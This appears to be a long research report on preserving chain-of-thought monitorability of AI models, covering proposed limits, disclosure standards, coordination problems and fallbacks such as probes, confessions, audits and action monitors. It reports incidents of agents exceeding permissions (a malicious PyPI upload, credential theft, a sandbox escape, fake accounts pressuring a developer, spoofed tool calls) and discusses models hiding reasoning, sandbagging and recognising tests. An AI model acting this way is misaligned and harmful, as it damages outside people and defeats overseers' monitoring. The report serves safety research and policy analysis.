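Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 of every million tasks, and its monitor can detect 90 of these cases but misses 10. More answer training would halve the misbehaviour to 50 cases, but the monitor would then detect only 20 and miss 30. In each round of repairs, the developer eliminates half of the detectable cases and none of the others.

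| Rounds of repair | Misbehaviour per million, readable model | Misbehaviour per million, less readable model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 1 | 55 | 40 |
| 2 | 32.5 | 35 |
| 3 | 21.3 | 32.5 |

The less readable model starts with far fewer cases of misbehaviour but has more than the readable model after two rounds of repairs. With further repairs, the readable model's total approaches 10 and the less readable model's approaches 30. The developer may also overestimate what the answer training achieved. Detected cases fall from 90 to 20, so a developer who still believes that the monitor catches 90% will estimate that about 22 cases remain. The training will seem to have removed 78% of the misbehaviour when it removed half.

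The result depends on the extra training making more cases undetectable. If the monitor still missed only 10, the less readable model would stay ahead in every round. The argument also assumes that the developer has time to make repairs. If an agent breaks into another company's systems, nothing its developer later learns from the reasoning will undo the damage. Some bad answers are also hard to spot, such as a subtle error in a large program.

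Readable reasoning has already helped people investigate a serious failure. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, said the investigators relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought. The agents had spoofed some of their tool calls, so the record of their actions was not always reliable on its own.

A developer can usually regain lost monitorability, though doing so may be hard. Developers normally keep earlier versions of a model and can return to one, but they lose the training done since. They could also try to repair the reasoning, though the method in *Monitorability Is Trainable* recovered only part of the loss on science questions. Because going back discards more training the longer a run has continued, a developer that treats readable reasoning as a limit has good reason to test throughout the run instead of only at the end.

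### What the 2025 position paper recommends

The joint paper by Korbak and colleagues asks frontier developers to treat monitorability as one contributor to a model's safety. It recommends that they develop standard tests that show when reasoning is monitorable enough, and publish the results, methods and limitations in system cards. It also recommends that they consider the scores when deciding whether to train or release a model, along with how well their monitoring works and how likely the model is to misbehave.

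The paper gives examples of such decisions. If monitorability falls during training, a developer might use an earlier checkpoint (a saved version of the model). A developer that releases a model with an architecture whose reasoning people can't monitor should explain that choice in the system card. But if grading the reasoning greatly improved alignment and reduced monitorability only slightly, a developer might reasonably accept the loss.

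That last example is incompatible with an absolute limit, unless the model stays above the limit after the small loss. Korbak and colleagues also warn that firm commitments to preserve reasoning in its present form could rule out better safety methods. They find it plausible, "though far from clear", that some forms of training on the reasoning could substantially improve alignment. The paper therefore supports measurement and restraint more than it supports a fixed numerical limit. Its authors wrote as individuals, so it doesn't commit their employers.

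Someone who wants a limit can reply that a company makes its overall judgement just before release, when it has already spent the money and its competitors are releasing models too. A numerical limit chosen a year earlier is harder to dismiss.

### Promises and calls for a standard

OpenAI has come closest to promising a limit. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, it promised to let monitorability fall only so far unless it found "new ways to demonstrate alignment generalization", meaning other ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. This exception is sensible in principle, because readable reasoning would matter less if developers had a reliable substitute. But the statement gives no number or metric, and OpenAI would presumably judge for itself whether a substitute was good enough.

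Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, said in September 2026 that the company still believed a certain level of monitorability was required and would soon share more of its thinking. In November, Pachocki and colleagues called monitorability a "core pillar" of OpenAI's safety cases and predicted in the same study that it would decline further. If they are right, OpenAI will eventually have to say what level it requires.

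Pachocki argues that voluntary frameworks should develop into "widely mandated safety bars for continued development", enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies. Until shared bars exist, he hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. Mills reported that Pachocki told reporters OpenAI had been talking to outside organisations about possible concrete standards. His essay does not propose a particular level of monitorability.

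Others responded to Astra's release with similar calls. Daniel Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to get an industry-wide standard established, which he said would take careful technical specifications as well as political will. Korbak wanted the leading companies to commit jointly to never training a frontier-scale model that people could not monitor. Micah Carroll, another OpenAI researcher, argued that agreeing on shared bounds was in everyone's interest.

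Most of this discussion was about architecture, after reports that Astra did more of its processing without writing it down. A ban on particular architectures would not affect spillover, which occurs in ordinary models. A standard based on measured monitorability would cover both problems, because it would apply regardless of what reduced monitorability.

### Reporting and verification

Developers would have to report comparable figures before anyone could enforce a shared limit. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators. Naturalness and faithfulness describe the quality of the reasoning, while detection and uplift describe how well monitoring works. It also proposes that developers give outsiders access to the reasoning. Its audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none disclosed all four indicators, but each indicator had been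 reported by at least one frontier developer. The proposals therefore seem feasible, though the figures may not yet be comparable.

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) recommends reporting opaque serial depth, roughly the longest chain of computing steps a model can perform without passing through readable text. Companies could instead compare how much a new method improves a model's abilities without written reasoning with how much it improves the model overall. A disproportionate improvement in abilities without written reasoning would be a warning sign.

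The proposal covers all general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public ones of six months earlier. This includes prototypes that a company uses only for research, because stopping work on a prototype is easier than abandoning a finished product. Outside experts would check the reports, perhaps every six months, and run their own experiments. They might not need to see a secret architecture, since interviews with employees and a way for staff to report false claims could be enough.

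Redwood Research also wants each company to publish a policy on how it trades performance against monitorability when it develops architectures, and what evidence would convince it that a suspect architecture was safe to monitor. A company could write the same kind of policy for answer training. It would have to state, for example, how much monitorability it would give up for a given reduction in harmful answers.

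In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) asked all frontier developers to publish how their models' abilities without written reasoning change as pretraining improves, as OpenAI has done. This would help a developer predict, before paying to train its next model, when that model might reach a limit.

Some reporting may already go to a regulator. Constantin (2026) writes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI turns the position paper's request for reporting into a filing to the EU's AI Office. Reporting is weaker than a limit, because a developer can report a steep fall in readability and still release the model.

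US state laws require developers to report safety incidents, but *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) says they do not specify what investigation should follow or what evidence developers must keep. A developer might therefore report an incident without having kept the reasoning that would explain it.

In *Suspicious Minds* (2026), published in the law and national security publication Lawfare, Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter argue for protecting monitorability mainly because AI that people cannot monitor undermines accountability. They argue that developers must not gain capability at the expense of "scrutability". They cite the Hugging Face incident and similar ones, in which Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department and Google's Gemini escaped from an external test environment and hacked several companies.

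In cases like these, a court or regulator may want to know whether an agent understood that it was exceeding its permissions, and whether its developer had seen warning signs. The agent's actions alone may not answer either question. Readable reasoning would be useful evidence, although it might omit the real motive. People harmed by an agent may need the same evidence to show who was responsible, so the asymmetry is a concern for the public as well as the developer.

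### Where the limit would be

One way to choose a limit is to start from how much uncaught misbehaviour is tolerable. If a model misbehaves *b* times per million tasks and the developer will tolerate *u* uncaught cases, then the monitor has to catch at least this share:

minimum share caught = 1 − *u* ÷ *b*

With *u* = 10, the monitor has to catch 90% of cases if the model misbehaves 100 times per million tasks, but only 80% if it misbehaves 50 times. If the model misbehaves only 10 times, the monitor wouldn't need to catch any cases. So the formula lets a developer relax the limit as alignment improves, which is close to the view that some loss is acceptable.

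But developers estimate *b* partly by reading the reasoning, so they might relax the limit just when the reasoning had become less revealing. This is a good reason to keep the limit fixed unless independent evidence shows that behaviour has improved. Carroll's argument points towards a stricter limit over time. He notes that the risk from a given amount of misalignment grows with a model's capabilities, so the tolerable number of uncaught cases should fall.

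The developer also has to decide what the monitor may read. OpenAI tested Astra with monitors that read only its reasoning, only its actions, or both. A limit based on the combined monitor would suit a developer who mainly wants to prevent harmful acts. But the reasoning could then deteriorate considerably without breaching the limit, as long as the actions stayed easy to interpret. To protect against spillover, the developer would need a separate limit for the monitor that reads only reasoning. That monitor is also more useful for detecting deliberate underperformance, where the only action may be a wrong answer.

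Guan and colleagues' g-mean² is an obvious candidate for the metric, but averaging it across kinds of misbehaviour could hide a serious failure. A model that scored 0.9 on three kinds and 0.1 on a fourth would average 0.70. Setting a minimum score for each kind would prevent this. The developer would also have to use the same monitor for every test, because a better monitor could raise the score even if the reasoning became less readable.

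Korbak and colleagues add that a monitor's accuracy does not determine whether it prevents harm. A monitor with many false alarms may still be useful if the developer can easily have the model try again after each one. But a monitor that does well on ordinary cases may fail when a model or an attacker is trying to evade it.

Sampling error also matters. If a monitor catches 80 of 100 cases of cheating, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points in either direction, so the developer could not be confident that the true rate was above a limit of 75%. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 1,600 cases. For rare and serious misbehaviour, developers may have to create most of the cases artificially.

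### Training to the test

A developer with a firm limit has an incentive to raise the score by any means available. Guan and colleagues released most of OpenAI's test data in 2026, so other developers can use the same tests, but they can also train on them. A model trained on this data could learn to reason openly about impossible coding tasks and suggested answers without becoming more open elsewhere. This could happen by accident if a later model's pretraining data included the released data.

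Choosing between checkpoints can inflate the score even if nobody trains on the tests. Suppose a monitor would catch 80% of the cheating by each of 20 checkpoints, and the developer tests each one on 100 cases. The highest score will usually be about 87% by chance alone. The developer can correct for this by testing the chosen checkpoint again on new cases.

If a company applies the limit repeatedly, dropping training methods whose models fail the test and keeping those whose models pass, it will gradually select methods that do well on the test. Some of these methods will produce models that are easier to monitor, but others may produce models that recognise the test. Developers select for silent cheating in a similar way when they fix only the faults their monitors find.

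Developers can still train for monitorability. The mutual-information method uses no monitor or labels, so a developer could use it to improve the reasoning and then measure the result with separate tests. The final tests would have to stay secret, preferably held by an outside organisation.

Redwood Research's proposed stress tests are harder to game. Testers would give a model an ordinary task and a harmful side task, then see whether it could complete the side task without being caught. They would start with a simple instruction to avoid the monitor, then search for better prompts, and finally train the model to evade detection. The training matters because a model might deliberately do badly when only asked to hide its reasoning. Testers would also examine misbehaviour from real use, looking especially for plans with large steps missing from the model's written reasoning.

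Stress tests measure how well a model could hide its reasoning, while standard tests mostly measure how much it reveals by default. A limit on training could use both. Because the stress tests are adversarial, a developer would find it hard to pass them by teaching the model to appear to reason openly.

### The price in worse answers

In the earlier worked example, a developer that had promised to keep bland reasoning below 30% would have had to stop training after seven updates. About 62% of the answers would then be acceptable, compared with 86% after about 50 updates. The loss is usually smaller than this, but a developer would still have reason to look for alternatives before stopping. Reward targeting or separate models might allow training to continue within the limit.

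A developer can also use more computing power to keep a model's reasoning readable. OpenAI found in 2025 that a smaller model that reasons for longer can be easier to monitor than a larger one of similar ability, though it costs more to run. Users might then pay more for equally good answers.

A limit leaves the developer to choose what to change when a model falls below it. The developer could reduce the answer training or the pretraining, or reverse a change in architecture. A company under commercial pressure might keep whatever makes the model more capable and cut some of its safety training, even if the safety training had caused little of the decline. Training for honesty might even have made the reasoning more open. A good rule would require the developer to find out what caused the decline before deciding what to undo.

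Whether worse answers are worth accepting depends on how the model is used. A chatbot without tools harms people mainly through its answers, which users and graders can read, so a strict limit would give up a clear benefit for a smaller one. An agent that works for hours on a company's systems can do harm that nobody notices, so its developer has a greater need for informative reasoning. The case for a strict limit is strongest for those agents and for models that help train their successors, because an undetected fault in such a model could affect later ones.

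### The cost of acting alone

A developer that accepts worse answers or higher costs to keep reasoning readable may lose customers to one that doesn't. Delaney, Guest and Araujo, in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe this as a coordination problem. They are mainly concerned that models that reason in something other than human language could perform as well at lower cost. All developers might be better off if everyone preserved readable reasoning, but each has an incentive to abandon it.

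Suppose two companies each have a limit. A company that drops its limit while the other keeps it takes 3 units of profit from its rival. If both drop their limits, neither takes profit from the other. Each dropped limit also raises the risk of a serious incident, which costs each company 2 units. The table shows one company's result.

| | Rival keeps its limit | Rival drops its limit |
|---|---|---|
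| Company keeps its limit | 0 | −5 |
| Company drops its limit | +1 | −4 |

Whatever the rival does, the company does better by dropping its limit. The rival faces the same choice, so both drop their limits and end up at −4, when they would have had 0 if both had kept them.

The usual reply is that customers and regulators need monitoring too. A bank may not want an agent it cannot supervise, and a regulator may refuse to accept one. If a company that dropped the limit lost such customers, its gain from doing so might be 1 unit instead of 3. It would then get −1 by dropping the limit and 0 by keeping it if its rival kept the limit, or −4 by dropping it and −3 by keeping it if its rival dropped the limit. Keeping the limit would be the better choice in both cases. Pachocki likewise expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly hold back AI progress, which would make monitorability valuable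 to developers themselves.

This reply is weaker while customers can't compare how monitorable models are. They notice a worse answer at once, but most companies hide the raw reasoning, so customers have to trust the developer's account of it. Customers also bear only part of the harm from a serious incident, so they may not be willing to pay enough to protect everyone else. Verified public scores for monitorability would help with the first problem, but the second requires an agreement or a law.

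Delaney and colleagues argue that the right form of coordination, whether voluntary agreements, domestic policy or international agreements, depends on how much preserving monitorability costs developers compared with its benefit to society. Whatever the cost, they recommend that developers publish test results, that governments prepare ways to verify compliance, and that outside researchers work on monitoring new architectures in case efforts to preserve current ones fail. One of the three researchers wrote when the report came out that protecting readable reasoning was probably still worthwhile, but that the case for policy seemed less clear than when they began, partly because policy might backfire.

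The large developers could agree on a standard through an existing body, the Frontier Model Forum. Its *Issue Brief* (2026) on monitorability presents readable reasoning as a partial remedy for the difficulty of seeing how a model reaches its output. A common test would be a realistic first step, since companies could adopt it before agreeing on a numerical limit. A company that kept its limit could also use the test to prove to customers what they were getting for the higher price.

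## The case for relying less on readable reasoning as models improve

Limiting how much monitorability is lost in training is justified only if a model's reasoning is informative today and will stay informative for some time. Some critics think that written reasoning was never a reliable record of how a model reached its answer, so protecting it isn't worthwhile even now. Others think it is useful now but will become less informative whatever developers do, so giving up good answer training would preserve it only briefly. Both groups would train answers fully and look for other ways to learn about a model. But their arguments need different evidence and are in tension, because the less the reasoning ever revealed, the less developers lose when it becomes less informative.

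### An unreliable record

The best-known evidence that reasoning is unreliable comes from experiments Anthropic published in April 2025. The researchers gave two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. Some hints were innocent, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option, while others were more troubling, such as a message telling the model it had gained unauthorised access to the system, followed by the answer. When a model used a hint, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint.

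On average, Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39%. For the group of hints that included the one about unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Reasoning that omitted the hint was usually much longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the models were not omitting hints to be brief. Anthropic also trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard maths and coding problems, expecting it to depend more on its reasoning and therefore mention hints more often. The rate rose at first, then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

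In a further experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose these answers more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test settings they mentioned the hint in under 2% of cases. They often wrote a false justification for the wrong answer. Nobody had penalised them for mentioning the hint, so this resembles Yan and Hewitt's later finding that a faulty reward can make reasoning uninformative without any pressure to conceal.

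*Reasoning models don't always say what they think* used questions that were easy enough to answer without written reasoning, and the researchers limited their conclusion to such cases in their summary. One reader replied that the paper should hardly change anyone's view of monitoring, since people had always hoped it would work on harder tasks.

Anthropic later wrote in several system cards that tests of this kind no longer worked because its newer models had largely stopped using the hints. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* (2026) disputes this. It describes repeating the test on thirty models with an automated research system developed at Redwood Research. All of them still followed hints, though the newer Claude models did so less often than the old ones. Every model was also more likely to disclose a hint that pointed to a wrong answer than one that pointed to the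 right answer, by a median of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap arose because models sometimes solved a question on a second try without needing the hint. Excluding those questions reduced the gap to 19 points.

That is mildly encouraging for monitoring, since a model that follows a wrong hint is the more worrying case. The newest GPT-5.6 models were an exception: they followed wrong hints unusually often and rarely disclosed them. But the author could read only summaries of their reasoning, which may leave out hints that the original mentioned.

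The replication also casts some doubt on the 2025 figures. R1 followed wrong hints far less often than Anthropic had reported, and seemed to disclose them far more often. The choice of judge may explain part of the second difference. When Claude 3 Opus, a model from the period of the original study, judged the transcripts, the result was close to Anthropic's. The newer Claude Opus 4.8 found much more disclosure in the same transcripts. Without known correct verdicts, nobody can say which judge was right, so a figure such as 39% partly depends on how strict the judge is.

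An incident involving Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, was more serious than omitted hints. In a cybersecurity exercise, Anthropic told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a real security company's database. Throughout, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation.

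Anthropic at first accepted this and described the incident as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, but withdrew that reading in a later assessment. Its researchers restarted the model from points in the transcript and edited what it saw. When the edits made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but barely changed what it did, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same outputs one at a time without the earlier reasoning, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic calls this pattern biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions.

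The reasoning in this case was in plain English and discussed the question a monitor would need to check, but it was misleading. A new monitor that relied on it would have missed the incident, because it accepted the false explanation that the environment was simulated. This is a more serious failure than missing a hint that the reasoning never mentions.

Pachocki writes that if a developer takes a model with generally well-behaved thoughts and trains it hard enough on difficult goals, it can learn to bend those thoughts to reach the goal. He thinks recent incidents with another company's model probably showed this. Anthropic's evidence only partly fits. The company found biased reasoning in its reinforcement learning transcripts, but the rate did not rise during training, and it identified no single cause. Adding more alignment training to reinforcement learning made biased reasoning less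 common on a test that Anthropic had kept out of training. This supports training models more for good behaviour, though the lower rate could also mean that the bias had become harder to see.

### A source of evidence that may fade anyway

The other argument accepts that readable reasoning is useful today. But Pachocki says OpenAI can rely on it less and less because models increasingly work without writing anything down, get better at manipulating their own reasoning, and mix it with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise. These problems would remain even if developers stopped penalising answers.

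The UK's AI Security Institute reached a similar view after interviewing 25 experts from AI companies, governments, universities and other organisations. In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues identify more than twenty ways in which people could lose the ability to check what AI systems do. For example, future systems might store memories as lists of numbers instead of text, or keep changing their weights between sessions. They conclude that today's oversight depends on features of current models that are likely to erode unless developers act. Some experts disagreed about whether models that reason without text would become dominant.

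How much time a developer gains by holding back on answer training depends on what is causing the decline in monitoring. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of misbehaviour today, this falls by 10 percentage points a year, and monitoring stops being worthwhile below 50%. Monitoring then stays worthwhile for three years. If additional answer training would cause a further one-time drop of 5 points, that period shrinks to two and a half years, so forgoing the training gains six months. But if answer training causes half of the yearly decline, forgoing it would slow the decline to 5 points a year and extend the period to six years.

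People who expect readable reasoning to fade therefore need to show both that the decline is steep and that most of it comes from something other than answer training. A developer who accepts either argument needs other ways to find out what a model is doing. The main candidates are monitors that read the model's internal activity, confessions, audits before release, and monitoring of actions. Safety training could weaken each of these in a different way.

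### Reading the model's internal activity

As a language model processes text, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is the simplest monitor that uses them. Researchers collect the activations from examples they have labelled, such as honest and deceptive answers, and fit one weight to each number. For new text, the probe multiplies each activation *h* by its weight *w*, adds the results and a constant *b*, and turns the total into a probability:

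probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*w* · *h* + *b*))

Suppose a probe uses only two activations, 2 and −1, with weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and a constant of −1. The total is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of deception of about 82%. A real probe does the same with thousands of activations. It takes little extra computation, because the model computes the activations anyway, and it can work even if the model never writes its intention down. But a probe learns only from its labelled examples, so if those all involve simple lies, it may miss a case where a model is misleading itself about whether its target is real.

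By 2026, companies had begun using linear probes in products for some purposes. Taylor and colleagues call methods that look inside the model a promising backstop, but consider them not mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. More advanced methods, which try to work out what a model's activations represent, are still experimental tools for audits. Anthropic's experience with Mythos 5 shows both their value and their limits. The system card reports that when the model took reckless or destructive actions, analysis of its internals indicated that it was aware of crossing a line. In the PyPI incident, this kind of analysis gave only weak evidence that the model's statements were more confident than its internal state.

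Grading answers doesn't directly train a model to evade a probe, but it changes the weights that produce the activations the probe reads. A probe fitted to one version of a model may work less well on the next, so developers would need to refit and test it after each round of safety training. There is some reason to expect the underlying information to survive, since a model that has learned to leave a forbidden file out of its report probably has to keep track of having opened it. That reason no longer holds if the developer includes the probe's output in the reward, because the model could then get a higher reward by changing its activations until the probe no longer detects the behavior. Redwood Research warns that training against internal evidence, like training against the reasoning, gives up much of that evidence's value for monitoring.

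### Asking for a confession

A confession is a separate report that a model writes after finishing a task, stating whether it broke any rules or took shortcuts. The developer rewards the report for honesty alone and does not let an admission lower the grade for the task. Pachocki counts confessions among the monitors with access to a model's internals, because the model that did the work also writes the report. The model could therefore report things that appear in neither its reasoning nor its answer.

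Keeping the honesty grade separate from the task grade matters because a penalty for confessing can teach a model to lie. Suppose an honest confession earns 1 point, and a false denial earns 1 point if the grader misses it and 0 if the grader catches it, which happens 20% of the time. After cheating, confessing earns 1 point and denying earns 0.8 on average, so the model learns to confess even though the grader misses most lies. If confessing also lowers the task grade by 0.3 points, it earns only 0.7 overall, and the model learns to deny.

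Ordinary safety training could still make confessions less honest indirectly. The same weights produce both the answers and the confessions, so a developer who penalises a model for admitting failures in its answers might also teach it to deny them in its confessions. Training the model to answer honestly could instead make its confessions more honest.

Most training of this kind was at an early stage in May 2026, according to Taylor and colleagues. Many of the experts thought that, with enough effort, it could become a central part of oversight. They disagreed about whether honesty learned in training would last in real use, since a model might learn to confess only when it expects to be checked. Anthropic saw something similar when it questioned Mythos 5 about the PyPI incident. The model's answers were inconsistent, and it admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer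 would see its reply. Nobody had trained it to confess, so this does not count against the method, but the training would have to stop a model's answers from depending on who will see them.

A confession also requires the model to identify what it did wrong. A model may be unable to report hidden triggers planted in it, or bad behaviour that appears only in certain situations. A model that wrongly concludes through its reasoning that a real company is part of a simulation could honestly report that it harmed nobody.

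### Auditing before release

Developers also place a new model in simulated situations before release and look for bad behaviour. These audits produce direct evidence of what a model does, and developers can repeat them as often as they like. But an audit covers only the situations that somebody thought to build. Anthropic later found more severe misalignment in Mythos 5 than its audits had revealed. The company had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that contained signs of both simulation and reality and could not be solved within the permitted systems.

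Anthropic has since built such an exercise, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took the action only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about inferring from this improvement how the models would behave in the real world.

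The UK's AI Security Institute found that, during a test, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models tested, but disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being tested.

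Taylor and colleagues say that models' ability to recognise tests already threatens the validity of some audits, and safety training can make this worse. If a developer trains a model on scenarios that resemble its audits, the model may learn to recognise the audits and behave well in them without improving elsewhere. Redwood Research gives this as an example of how a developer can accidentally damage its own measurements. Readable reasoning is one of the few ways to notice this, because a model sometimes writes that it thinks it is in a test. Audits are a poor replacement for readable reasoning because they get harder to interpret as the reasoning becomes less readable. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 did not always write down its awareness of being evaluated, and that its reasoning was denser and contained more jargon than that of earlier models.

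### Watching what the model does

Monitoring a model's actions depends least on its openness. A monitor reads the commands an agent sends, the files it changes and the systems it contacts, and can block an action before it takes effect. Anthropic tested several monitors on its past incidents, and its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. Its filters on cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5, the general-use version of the model, would have blocked all three main incidents, and the filters that check autonomous actions in its coding product would have blocked two. During the incidents, the models were running without these safeguards, as is usual in such exercises.

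These results are encouraging, particularly since the monitor that relied on reasoning missed the worst of the three incidents. But Anthropic ran the tests after it knew what had happened, and breaking into another company's computers is conspicuous. Taylor and colleagues describe action monitoring as a floor for oversight, because it works when an action is plainly incriminating but is not enough on its own. Subtly wrong research or a deliberately poor answer can look like an honest mistake.

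Answer training probably affects this method less than the others, because a harmful act still has an effect, however the model describes it. But penalising the crudest forms of an action may teach the model subtler ones. OpenAI's agents also spoofed some of their tool calls in the Hugging Face incident, so a developer that relies on actions needs accurate logs that the agent cannot alter.

### Who already relies less on reasoning

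Among the leading developers, Anthropic seems to rely least on readable reasoning in its formal safety case. Commenting on the April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Redwood Research wrote that the company "does not currently rely much on CoT monitorability" for the claims in its risk report, and that it had therefore not made preserving monitorability a top priority.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is consistent with this case. Its argument about misalignment has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that known misalignment is unlikely to cause much harm, and that severe misalignment across a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. None of the eight is that the models' reasoning is readable. Anthropic bases the claim about unnoticed misalignment on its experience with earlier models, exercises in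 which it trained models adversarially, a review of its training processes and an alignment assessment. A report from February had given more prominence to the models' limited ability to reason opaquely, which is close to saying that they had to write their plans down. Readable reasoning may still matter indirectly, since a model that can hide little of its reasoning has fewer covert capabilities.

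Anthropic relies on its models' reasoning more in its investigations and monitoring than in its headline claims. It investigated the cybersecurity incidents primarily by reading what the models did along with the explanations in their reasoning, and its newest monitors for sabotage and recklessness also use the reasoning. But its overall assessment changed because of the models' behaviour. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the company raised this risk from "very low" in February to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents.

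The evaluation group METR reviewed the August argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Still, their findings are a reason to doubt that Anthropic's approach proves developers can do without readable reasoning. If limited capabilities keep the risk low, that protection will weaken as the models improve.

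A company that relies little on readable reasoning also has less incentive to protect it. Redwood Research's Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic's models put significantly less of their thinking into words than OpenAI's do, largely because of how Anthropic trains them. He does not think the accidental grading of reasoning was the main cause. OpenAI, by contrast, has so far chosen to rely on readable reasoning. Pachocki calls monitoring it the company's "primary bet", although he also wants to combine it with monitors that read activations.

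### The case for keeping it a while longer

Defenders of monitoring can accept the hint experiments and still reject the conclusion, because a developer can discover a model's habit even if only some of its traces are faithful. Suppose a model takes the same shortcut in ten tasks and mentions it 25% of the time. The chance that at least one trace reveals it is 1 − 0.75^10, or about 94%. At 2%, the rate in Anthropic's experiment with rewarded hints, the chance is only 18% with ten tasks but 87% with a hundred.

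The calculation assumes that each trace gives an independent chance of disclosure. If a model always leaves out one kind of motive, more traces won't help. A 25% chance of detection is also plainly inadequate for stopping a single disastrous act, so reasoning is more useful for learning what a model tends to do than for guaranteeing that it won't do something once. Anthropic's researchers made the same distinction in 2025, writing that monitoring might still reveal undesired behaviour but would be unlikely to catch rare and catastrophic acts reliably when the task needed no written reasoning.

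Those who expect readable reasoning to fade must consider that it may do so before its replacements are ready. Taylor and colleagues found that reasoning was the most informative source for monitoring in 2026, that it was under significant pressure, and that the new methods were not ready to replace it. Taylor informally described current oversight as "Not great, not terrible". A developer could give up readable reasoning with little loss once the replacements were ready, so keeping it for six more months could matter a great deal if they arrive in that time.

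Readable reasoning can also help researchers develop the methods that may replace it, such as probes and confessions. To fit a probe for cheating, they need known examples of cheating, which are much easier to find when a model writes about it. To test a confession, they need something to compare it with, such as the model's reasoning. Reasoning is an imperfect standard, as the PyPI incident showed, but researchers can check it against the model's actions and the results of edited transcripts, as Anthropic did. If the reasoning deteriorates before the other methods mature, developers will have less evidence for validating them.

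Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers track and report changes in how well people can oversee their models, preserve the features that make oversight possible, and invest in newer methods as fallbacks. A developer could follow this advice and still accept some loss of readability from training that clearly improves answers, provided it first checks that its probes and action monitors catch the misbehaviour that the reasoning no longer reveals.

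## Does answer training explain the decline in frontier models?

In the small-model experiments, researchers could attribute the change in the reasoning to the answer penalty because they had trained comparison models without it. The cause is harder to identify in frontier models because each one differs from its predecessor in pretraining, data, rewards and sometimes architecture, and outsiders mostly see test results for the finished model. Those results were reassuring until March 2026 and much worse by September. Companies had been grading answers throughout, so answer training can explain the sudden decline only if it became stronger or started to have more effect.

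### The results up to March 2026

OpenAI's December 2025 suite contains 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Two of its three kinds of test were described earlier: intervention tests, such as those that add a hint or warning to the prompt, and outcome-property tests, such as the impossible coding tasks. The third kind, process tests, uses problems with few valid solutions, such as a maths problem that can be solved only with certain theorems. Experts list the possible solutions, and the monitor has to work out which one the model used. Guan and colleagues confirmed that the suite could detect simple models they had trained to obscure their reasoning, so it should pick up a crude loss of monitorability.

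Monitorability was fairly good for most of the frontier models. The main exception was a test of whether a monitor could recognise reasoning about pleasing the user, where monitorability was very low.

OpenAI also ran the tests at successive points in two of its frontier reinforcement learning runs. Monitorability rose in the early steps and changed little afterwards. The researchers had given three reasons why it might fall: length limits could encourage models to write less, random noise in the updates could make the reasoning drift, and grading answers could cause conditional spillover.

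These pressures did not add up to a visible loss in those two runs, but each may still have had an effect that the others offset. For example, if rewards for correct answers raised the score by 0.05 and penalties on unwelcome answers lowered it by 0.04, the researchers would have measured a gain of 0.01. OpenAI does not break down the rewards in its account of the study, and it warns that much larger runs might still do harm.

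The same study contains evidence that model size contributes to the decline, independently of safety training. OpenAI pretrained a family of models over a hundredfold range of computing power, then trained them all by reinforcement learning on the same maths, science and coding tasks. This comparison produced the finding that a smaller model reasoning for longer can be easier to monitor. Because all the models learned from the same tasks, differences in safety training cannot explain it. A larger network does more computation for each token it writes, so it can do more reasoning that never appears in the text. However, OpenAI trained each model only once, and one of the middle sizes did not fit the trend.

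OpenAI published a second reassuring result in March 2026. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* measured controllability, or how well a model can follow instructions about the form or content of its own reasoning. The researchers paired each of more than 13,000 tasks from existing benchmarks with an instruction, such as to reason only in lowercase letters or to avoid certain words. The score was the share of reasoning traces in which the model complied.

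The 13 models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, but kept breaking it. Telling them that somebody was monitoring their reasoning raised the scores only slightly. Larger models did somewhat better, but longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning lowered the scores. In one open 7-billion-parameter model that learned only from maths problems, controllability fell more than tenfold during training.

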